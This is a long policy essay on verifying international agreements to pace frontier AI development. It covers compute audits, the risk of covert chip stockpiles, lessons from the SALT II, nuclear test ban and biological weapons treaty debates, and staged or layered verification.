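A growing group of people in AI companies wants a way to slow development without stopping it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and could lose the ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for an immediate slowdown or say how slow progress should be.

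IFP separated the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that preparing to pace it is a good response. IFP found some evidence for the first. In one experiment on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The evidence that automation was making AI improve faster was weaker. Anthropic's own tests showed faster improvement, but Epoch AI's tests in August did not.

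IFP thinks the other two claims rest more on argument than on measurement, but that the possible harm is serious enough to justify preparation. It recommends 23 measures, including a demonstration data centre that outsiders could fully verify and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute without cooperation. It also criticises the word "pacing" as vague. Its own version of pacing would take effect only if automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have reasons to move staff and chips from the dangerous research to safety work or to deploying existing AI, though AI could still improve much faster than it does now.

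Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer more specific rules:

- a temporary pause on improving the leading models
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for published safety research, perhaps 70 and 25 percent
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, or some similar period
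- a limit on the risk that each company may create, as judged by outside assessors

The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for everything else. To check that companies met these shares, auditors would need to know what each company's chips were doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to produce the audited compute reports that Lifland proposed. Companies would log every job's chip-hours, user, and the data or model involved. They would then sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

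Each report would also describe a random sample of the projects that supposedly do not advance capabilities, perhaps 30, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of that compute went to mislabelled projects, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent for one report, but a year of reports would almost certainly include one. Sampling works only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project, which may be difficult when safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

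In their example of what companies might disclose, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute without pacing and 20 percent with it. For the state with a million chips, full compliance would cut the number of chips doing this research from 660,000 to 200,000. If the state complies only on its 800,000 covered chips and uses all 200,000 hidden ones for the research, the number still falls to 360,000, achieving about 65 percent of the intended cut.

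A ban that depended on keeping research compute below 100,000 chips would have failed in the same circumstances. Pacing can still help despite the gap because its benefit grows with each extra month to find faults and improve safeguards. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, losing a third of the slowdown to hidden chips would be bad, but the rest would still be valuable.

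For companies within one country, confidence matters more than coverage, because the government knows where their main data centres are and the harder task is to find out which jobs advance AI. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors with access to a whole laboratory could begin with the jobs that use the most compute. Between rival states, coverage would matter more, because a 6 percent error on the covered chips would amount to 48,000 chips, less than a quarter of the uncovered stock.

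### Could a hidden project overtake everyone who complies?

A slowdown makes an honest state easier to overtake. If the state slows its research while a rival's secret project does not, the rival may eventually build a dangerous system first. The time gained for safety would then be of little use, and harm that had been rising gradually would jump.

The danger depends on how much research compute the honest side keeps. In the table, the cheating state has a million chips and hides 200,000 of them. It uses all the hidden chips for research and obeys the rule on the rest. The table compares this state with two possible rivals, one that also has a million chips and one that has 14.4 million, roughly the estimated American total at the end of 2025.

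| Share of compute that the rule allows for capabilities research | Cheating state | Honest rival with 1 million chips | Honest rival with 14.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 360,000 | 200,000 | 2.9 million |
| 5% | 240,000 | 50,000 | 720,000 |
| 1% | 208,000 | 10,000 | 144,000 |
| 0% | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |

The rival of equal size does less research than the cheating state under every rule in the table. The larger rival stays ahead until the allowed share falls below about 1.5 percent. A deep slowdown is therefore much more vulnerable to cheating than a mild one, and a complete ban lets even a small secret project gain on everyone else.

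The comparison may overstate the larger rival's advantage, because its chips are divided among several companies. A fifth of OpenAI's compute in December 2025, for example, was about 348,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than the cheating state could use under the 20 percent rule. American companies would have a clear advantage only if they could learn from one another's research. Publishing that research would help them do so, but it would also help the secret project.

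*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a member of the team behind the scenario, estimates this leakage. If all research became public while model weights stayed secret, a covert project could use about 38 percent of others' progress. If selected auditors released only safety information, the figure would be 24 percent, and under strict secrecy it would be 7 percent. But the public would then learn much less about whether the AI systems were safe.

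A covert project would still have far less compute than its competitors. By the team's median estimate, a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Astral Codex Ten describes a somewhat different case, in which China hides 1.5 percent of its chips and needs more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Plan A is to use those years to improve safety, and therefore to keep the slowdown from lasting much longer.

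*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or gets close enough to force others to react, at around 20 percent. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A 20 percent chance may be an improvement on an unrestrained race, but it would be hard to call verification adequate if the agreement's purpose were to rule out a secret superintelligence.

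Rodriguez and Cox report a more reassuring view, that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. But states might not declare all of these data centres. Even the remaining 1 percent of compute would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, more than twice the stock in the example.

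Honest states could respond to a secret project if they noticed it in time. Under a mild slowdown, they would still have their chips, researchers and latest models, and could quickly return to full speed. This makes a missed violation less harmful, as long as they discover it before the project succeeds. A ban that dismantled laboratories would leave states with less to restart.

Another safeguard in Plan A may prevent a renewed race at full speed if the agreement collapses, but it would also make undeclared chips more valuable. New American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy its own chips if the agreement collapsed and its rival tried to seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller, agreed reserves. If each reserve held 500,000 chips, a state with 200,000 hidden ones would have 40 percent more than its rival.

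There is also a case for slowing down without any agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. *America First* develops the same idea but calls it speculation and notes that nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models. If the dependence is strong, a secret Chinese project would also slow down, and the United States could accept a larger gap. If it is weak, a unilateral slowdown could give away the American lead with no checks on China.

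Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long the slowdown must last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recounts that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and would probably require international coordination. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, negotiators can accept a gap that would take a secret project several years to exploit. If Lifland is right, the slowdown must last long enough for a secret project to exploit that gap, so it needs nearly as much coverage as a ban.

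### The six purposes compared

Scher and colleagues stress the absolute number of unmonitored chips when an agreement aims to prevent superintelligence. The other judgements in the table are inferences from the three tests and the examples above. None of the named authors has compared the six purposes in this way.

| Purpose | Harm from one missed violation | How harm rises | Absolute or relative | 200,000 uncovered chips | What matters more |
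|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident warnings | Usually small | Gradually | Absolute | Acceptable | Confidence |
| Testing before wide release | Moderate, but large for dangerous open-weight models | Jumps when a model gains a dangerous skill | Absolute | Acceptable if releases are public and reversible | Confidence |
| Sharing benefits | Small and repairable | Gradually | Relative to what the state promised | Acceptable, and irrelevant if the promise is a fixed amount | Confidence for a fixed amount, coverage for a share |
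| Slowing automated AI research | Large | Gradually, then jumps if a secret project overtakes | Both | Acceptable only if honest states keep much more research compute | Confidence within a country, coverage between rivals |
| Keeping a military balance | Large | Gradually, unless a certain lead is decisive | Relative | Acceptable only if permitted forces are much larger | Coverage |
| Preventing superintelligence | Possibly irreversible | Jumps at an unknown threshold | Absolute | Unacceptable | Coverage |

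A treaty with several purposes has to meet the strictest standard of certainty that any of them needs, unless negotiators write separate rules for each. If the same article covered incident warnings and superintelligence, a verification gap that made the superintelligence rules ineffective could delay agreement on incident warnings.

### Rules that need fewer checks

States that cannot verify everything can choose rules that depend on fewer of the four checks in Baker and colleagues' scheme, such as a cap on the number of chips each state may own. The verifier has to count the declared chips and search for undeclared ones, but doesn't have to know what any of them compute. Model weights and training code therefore stay private, which makes the rule suitable for states that guard their companies' secrets closely. The search for hidden chips matters even more under such a cap, because a state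 that openly reaches its limit and secretly keeps 200,000 more chips has broken the rule whatever it uses them for.

By contrast, a rule on testing before release requires the verifier to check the model's identity, the test results and the safeguards, but the verifier can largely ignore the number of chips. Such a rule could begin before a reliable chip register exists. A limit on cluster size lies between the two, because inspectors have to see how many chips are together and whether fast cables connect them to others, but do not need to read the data.

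The wording of a limit can also remove the need to know a company's total compute. If a company must use 70 percent of its compute to serve customers, the auditor has to know the total, and hidden chips make the reported share wrong. If the rule instead requires at least 500,000 chips for customers, the auditor only needs to confirm that those chips are serving customers. But this second rule doesn't limit the company's other chips, so the rule could guarantee a supply of AI services without slowing research.

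Negotiators may also have to regulate something they can measure instead of what they care about. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a *safety case*, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to build or use. They analyse limits on training compute instead, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify such approvals. A verifier could be almost certain that every state had obeyed the compute limit and still be unsure whether the models trained within it were safe.

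States could introduce the less demanding rules first. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with transparency and other confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages. An incident alert system could start while 200,000 chips remained uncovered, and the ban on large training runs could wait until inspectors had found most of them. But Scher and colleagues also expect chips to spread and secret facilities to become more likely the longer states wait.

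## What makes governments accept or reject a known gap?

Analysts can calculate what a rival could do with 200,000 unwatched chips, but a government still has to decide whether to accept the risk. The United States faced similar decisions over a nuclear arms treaty in 1979, a nuclear test ban in 1999 and a biological weapons protocol in 2001. Critics raised doubts about verification each time, and all three agreements failed. Many of the critics also had objections that perfect verification would not have removed.

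### SALT II

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, a few months after the CIA had lost two listening posts in Iran. According to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979), the posts had helped the United States monitor most Soviet missile tests. The treaty allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and it counted an old missile as new if a key characteristic changed by more than 5 percent. American analysts needed good test data to notice such small changes. Senator Joseph Biden predicted that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the Senate.

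Senator John Glenn, whose colleagues looked to him for guidance on verification, wanted to vote for the treaty but doubted that the United States could still monitor the tests. Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied that developing a new missile takes about a decade and 20 to 30 test flights. He also argued that the United States could regain the lost capability in about a year, while the Soviet Union would need several years to complete a forbidden programme. On this view, a temporary gap is tolerable if it closes before anyone can exploit it.

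*SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported that several senators had overcome their doubts by late July. Barry Goldwater had read the Senate Intelligence Committee's secret 14-volume study and concluded that the United States could verify the treaty, but he still intended to vote against it. Sam Nunn would vote for it only if the defence budget rose by 4 to 5 percent in real terms.

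In October the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) graded the treaty's provisions by how confident the committee was that the United States could monitor them. Its confidence was high or fairly high for most limits on the number of weapons, moderate to high for most limits on their characteristics, and low for some provisions. The committee added that the grades described the uncertainty of monitoring, not the military importance of what monitoring might miss. Senators therefore had to judge for themselves whether the gaps mattered. The White House (1979) announced that the issue "has been satisfactorily resolved".

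Later that month the Foreign Relations Committee rejected two of Glenn's proposals, which would have barred the Soviet Union from obstructing American reception of test data and required it to announce tests in advance. Guidry (1979), in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, reports that the administration called such proposals "killer amendments" because they could have forced a long renegotiation. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, endorsed the treaty after Carter assured him in writing that new American missiles would go ahead.

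The full Senate never voted on the treaty. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and the White House (1980) cited the invasion in asking Byrd to delay the debate. Edward Rowny, a general who had taken part in the negotiations and opposed the treaty, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the treaty had only about 55 of the 67 votes it needed. His opposition may have biased that estimate, and one of Guidry's sources thought the vote was too close to call. But if Rowny was right, satisfying Glenn would not have been enough. Defence spending and Afghanistan mattered more to the outcome than verification did, even though verification could decide Glenn's vote.

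The Reagan administration largely kept to the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986, even while it accused the Soviet Union of violations. It could tolerate imperfect monitoring in an informal arrangement that it was free to leave.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, but the smallest ones are the hardest to detect. Before the Senate voted on the treaty in October 1999, it held three days of hearings on whether the United States could verify that others were complying and whether it could keep its own weapons safe and reliable without testing them, according to the Arms Control Association. Better sensors would have helped to detect foreign tests but could not have revealed a fault in an American warhead.

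The Senate Republican Policy Committee emphasised the American arsenal in a statement reprinted by International Information Programs, a US government information service. The committee warned that without tests the United States could not improve the safety of its weapons, find their defects or respond to new threats. Richard Lugar, a Republican with long experience of arms control, shared the worry about the arsenal and also doubted that the treaty's verification and enforcement would stop other countries from testing.

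Party politics made compromise harder. Lugar (1999) regretted the "abrupt and truncated" debate, and Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, quotes Senator Chuck Hagel's complaint that senators were "trapped in a political swamp". International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) describes how leading members of both parties tried and failed to postpone the vote, probably until 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*, the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, mostly along party lines, which left it 19 votes short of ratification.

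*Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (International Information Programs, 1999) reports that, after the vote, opponents of the test ban still supported the American moratorium on testing and thought the Senate could approve a ban in future. The moratorium stopped American tests without giving the United States any right to inspect other countries, but the United States could resume testing whenever it chose. Opponents who accepted this seem to have objected more to a permanent commitment than to the risk of undetected foreign tests. Their doubts about verification may have been sincere, but removing those doubts would probably not have won the vote.

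### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. By 2001, negotiators in Geneva had spent six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. In July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it. He argued that the protocol would do little to expose or deter cheats, and that visits would endanger the secrets of American companies and biodefence programmes.

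Fixing one of these problems would have made the other worse, because more thorough visits would have exposed more secrets. The Bush administration rejected the whole approach rather than ask for stronger inspections, and in December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. In September the *New York Times* had reported that the United States was conducting secret biodefence research close to the limits of the convention, which gave the government another reason to avoid visits.

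The doubts about verification were well founded, because vaccine and weapons laboratories can use much of the same equipment. The administration also gave these doubts more weight because it expected inspections to be burdensome. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the least monitoring that would deter cheating was more than the United States would accept at home.

### A test for accepting a gap

A government's choice can be written as a comparison of expected harm. Let N be the harm it expects without a deal, K the harm it suffers from a deal that both sides keep, and C the harm if it complies while its rival cheats successfully. As long as C is greater than K, the government should sign if the chance of successful cheating is less than

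(N − K) / (C − K)

With invented values of 40 for N, 10 for K and 100 for C, a government can accept up to a 33 percent chance of successful cheating. If it thinks having no deal would do half as much harm, the limit falls to 11 percent. Two officials could therefore both estimate the chance at 20 percent and still disagree about whether to sign.

If K is greater than N, the limit is negative, and even perfect verification would not make the deal worth signing. Many opponents of the test ban reasoned this way, thinking that a permanent halt to testing would damage American security even if everyone complied. In the biological weapons case, K included the secrets that inspectors might learn.

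For AI, N is the most disputed of the three. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction if states keep racing, so for them N is nearly as large as C. They should therefore prefer even an agreement with gaps to none, although they also have the most to gain from narrowing those gaps. An official who expects the race to produce prosperity and an American lead would set N low and demand much better verification.

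Without a deal, states would also have less information. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that SALT II made Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it the Soviet Union could have hidden them more freely. An AI agreement could have the same effect, since without one no state has to declare its chips to a rival. But a government that signs also restrains itself, so it may prefer to know less and remain free to compete.

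### When the stocks are unequal

C depends partly on how many chips the rival could hide, which differs greatly between the United States and China. The table uses the earlier estimates of each country's chip stock at the end of 2025.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock (H100-equivalents) | 14.4 million | 1.9 million |
| Uncovered at 80% coverage | 2.9 million | 370,000 |
| Uncovered chips compared with the rival's whole stock | About 150% | About 3% |
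| Coverage needed to leave only 200,000 uncovered | 98.6% | 89% |

If 80 percent of each country's chips had to be checked, the percentage would be equal, but more American chips would go unchecked than China owns in total. China could instead ask that each side have the same number of unchecked chips, which would require the United States to accept much more thorough inspection. The United States might object that hospitals, universities and other exempt users need more chips in a country that has more chips overall.

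The inequality matters most if the agreement imposes strict limits. Under a mild agreement, China would already face about 11.5 million declared American chips, and the uncovered chips would add a quarter to that number. Under a ban on advanced AI research, the uncovered chips would be the only American ones doing such research, so the gap could determine which country led.

Whether governments accept a gap also depends on what kind it is. A declared exemption for both sides' armed forces is easier to accept than a gap of the same size made up of one side's smuggled chips.

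### Trust in one's own intelligence

A government can accept weaker inspections if it expects its own spies and satellites to catch what inspectors miss. Suppose inspections have a 50 percent chance of finding a secret data centre. A state whose intelligence services have an independent 60 percent chance would find it 80 percent of the time. A second state, whose services have only a 10 percent chance, would find it 55 percent of the time. The same treaty would look much safer to the first state. Glenn doubted SALT II because the loss of the Iranian posts had weakened American intelligence, even though Soviet obligations had not changed.

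Confidence in intelligence can also be misplaced. The Senate committee recalled that American analysts had overestimated some Soviet deployments and underestimated others. Under the first SALT agreement, the United States thought it had prevented the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The Soviet Union then fitted the much larger SS-19 missile into slightly enlarged silos built for the SS-11. To avoid more surprises, the committee recommended that outside experts invent ways to cheat, using only what the Soviet Union probably knew about American intelligence. Analysts could then watch for signs of those methods. AI verifiers could do the same before an agreement takes effect, though this would reveal sensitive methods to more people.

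### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk, but not yet to accept verified limits. Their discussion of AI safety was an important result of Presidents Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

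Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the official accounts of Xi's visit to the White House later that month. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account said the two countries could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control". By late November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described both the dialogue and the emergency channel as moving forward.

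Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either side's AI development. They are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Both governments are still trying to win at AI. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Lim and Kok also report accusations of AI theft, which would make any access to laboratories more sensitive.

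Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on how to turn broad goals into specific claims that a verifier can check. They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and consider how the two countries could develop these tools in ways both would trust. They warn that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

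In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for repeatable tests by third parties, records that reveal tampering, and cryptographic proofs that keep a model's weights and data private. The article is evidence of serious Chinese interest in verification, but neither it nor the joint paper commits the Chinese government to anything.

### Would China sign, and would it comply?

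Some Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement. An article in The National Interest finds "partial compliance, selective interpretation, and strategic delay" in China's conduct under the 2020 trade agreement with the United States and since it joined the World Trade Organization. Negotiators therefore have reason to write precise rules and expect arguments over loopholes. This record is weaker evidence about whether China would hide a large AI project, because trade disputes often concern conduct that is already visible, and the hard part is getting the other side to change it.

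Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Better verification would not remove China's objection to such terms, because a well-verified agreement could hold it in second place more securely than a poorly verified one.

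The two objections call for different remedies. American negotiators would want more inspections to guard against cheating, but they might have to offer China more chips, a share in the benefits of advanced AI, or lower limits for the United States to persuade it to sign. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it could also make a secret reserve of chips more valuable to China in case the United States later carries out the threat.

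China has reasons to doubt the United States. American presidents signed SALT II and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate approved neither. The United States also left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with its nuclear limits. A Chinese negotiator might worry less about hidden American chips than about the United States abandoning the agreement after its next election, and might prefer commitments that both sides carry out at the same time.

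### Starting with the newest chips

Negotiators can make a gap easier to accept by agreeing on how it will shrink. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with the most advanced chips and widening coverage later. They estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that broader, more robust coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Newer chips are also easier to include because some already support confidential computing.

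At recent rates of sales growth, a first stage limited to the past year's chips would cover about 60 percent of computing power, and adding chips from the year before would raise this to 84 percent. A state with the equivalent of a million H100s would therefore start with the equivalent of up to 400,000 uncovered, enough for a large secret project. It would also know the schedule and could move forbidden work to the chips due to be covered last.

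The process might stall after the first stage, leaving an expensive system with a large gap. To prevent this, the treaty could let its limits lapse unless coverage reached 84 percent by an agreed date. This would give both sides a reason to keep expanding coverage, but a delay caused by real technical problems could also end the agreement.

States can also leave out of an agreement whatever they cannot yet verify. A War on the Rocks article describes how negotiators in 1963 failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests and settled for a treaty that permitted underground tests, because banning those would have required intrusive verification. The article recommends that designers of AI limits study the case, and considers monitoring training compute the most straightforward place to start. The drawback of the 1963 treaty was that testing moved underground and continued for decades. If an AI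 treaty covered only large training runs, companies might likewise put more effort into smaller experiments and into running existing models.

### Thresholds with a safety margin

A treaty can account for hidden chips by setting its training limit well below the level considered dangerous. Suppose the parties think that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous. A state could legally use covered chips to train a model up to the treaty's limit, then secretly copy it and continue training on 200,000 hidden H100s. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, those chips would add about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

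| Legal limit | Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 200,000 | 87 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200,000 | 130 days |
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 174 days |

Lowering the legal limit to a quarter gives the verifier only 43 more days to discover the secret work, and it restricts every honest developer. Finding half of the hidden chips gives the verifier 87 more days without further restricting lawful models. A safety margin is therefore a poor substitute for coverage when the gap is large. If the state had only 10,000 hidden chips, the secret work would take more than two years even under the higher limit, so a modest margin would be enough.

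### Combining independent checks

Adding a check that fails for different reasons than the existing ones can raise the chance of detection more than improving one of them. Harack and colleagues propose measuring a data centre's power use, heat and sound as well as its network traffic. Each sensor would have its own secure hardware, so a prover hiding forbidden work would have to falsify every record consistently. They also suggest monitoring network traffic both at the edge of the data centre and around smaller groups of chips, so anyone smuggling data would have to defeat at least two devices.

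Every additional sensor could also leak information. Power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data from a chip even when it uses confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think aggregated readings would be much safer, though they would give the verifier less detail. Harack and colleagues also report that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces, so verification equipment would need years of security work too.

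Both sides have to trust the verification equipment. Their engineers could develop it together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish the designs and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Publishing the designs attracts more scrutiny, but it also helps an attacker who finds a flaw and doesn't report it.

The parties must also agree how soon the verifier may examine the evidence. Harack and colleagues expect provers to want long delays, which protect their secrets, and verifiers to want short ones. If a forbidden run takes 90 days and the verifier can open the records only after 120, even a perfect check comes too late to stop it.

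### Agreed steps after an ambiguous finding

Some checks will produce evidence that neither proves nor disproves a violation. Baker and colleagues list five increasingly forceful responses. Some of the drawbacks in the table are theirs, and others follow from the earlier examples.

| Response | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The verifier asks the prover to explain | Time, which a cheat can use to prepare a story |
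| Focused investigation | Inspectors examine the suspicious site, activity or staff more intensively | More money and disruption than routine checks |
| More intrusive verification | Tests reveal more than a pass or fail, and people may eventually read the prover's code | Loss of confidentiality |
| Precautionary pause | The prover switches off some or all of its declared AI clusters | Lost work and income |
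| Partial penalty | Other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability | Possible punishment of an honest prover |

Asking the other side for clarification has worked before. Under SALT, the two sides could raise complaints in private at the Standing Consultative Commission. The Senate committee found that when the United States pressed the Soviet Union there about its growing concealment of weapons, the concealment stopped expanding, though it did not end. *SALT II*, which two researchers at Ohio State University wrote for a mock Senate hearing, treats the response to a request for clarification as evidence. A prover becomes less suspect if it quickly opens its records and more suspect if it stalls. The researchers would let the United States respond to suspicion without courtroom proof, for example by threatening to relax its own compliance in the same area.

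A more intrusive test can help settle a dispute, but it may also expose secrets. A pass or fail result contains almost no secret information, but a few thousand characters of output could explain an anomaly and also contain a valuable algorithm. Baker and colleagues would therefore widen access gradually, starting with the prover's own relevant employees and letting the verifier read the code directly only later.

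A pause protects quickly but is expensive. At $2 an hour for an H100, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations, switching off 800,000 covered chips for a week would waste about $270 million of computing time. If technical faults caused four such pauses a year, the waste would exceed $1 billion. A prover with 200,000 hidden chips could also keep using them throughout the pause.

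Partial penalties are meant for a prover that commits many small violations and has an excuse for each. Suppose it causes ten ambiguous findings, each with a 40 percent chance of being a real violation. If governments punish only what they can prove, it may go unpunished. If each finding brings 40 percent of the full penalty, the total equals four full penalties. An honest prover with ten unexplained faults would receive the same punishment, so the parties would need to seek clarification and investigate before imposing partial penalties.

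Agreeing on these steps in advance also limits a government's freedom to ignore evidence of a violation. The Senate committee found that evidence of possible Soviet violations of the first SALT agreement had sometimes been withheld from American officials who needed it. A treaty could require each side to raise a suspicious finding within, say, 30 days. But governments would then have less room to overlook a trivial breach for the sake of a useful agreement, and might have to reveal an intelligence source before they were ready.
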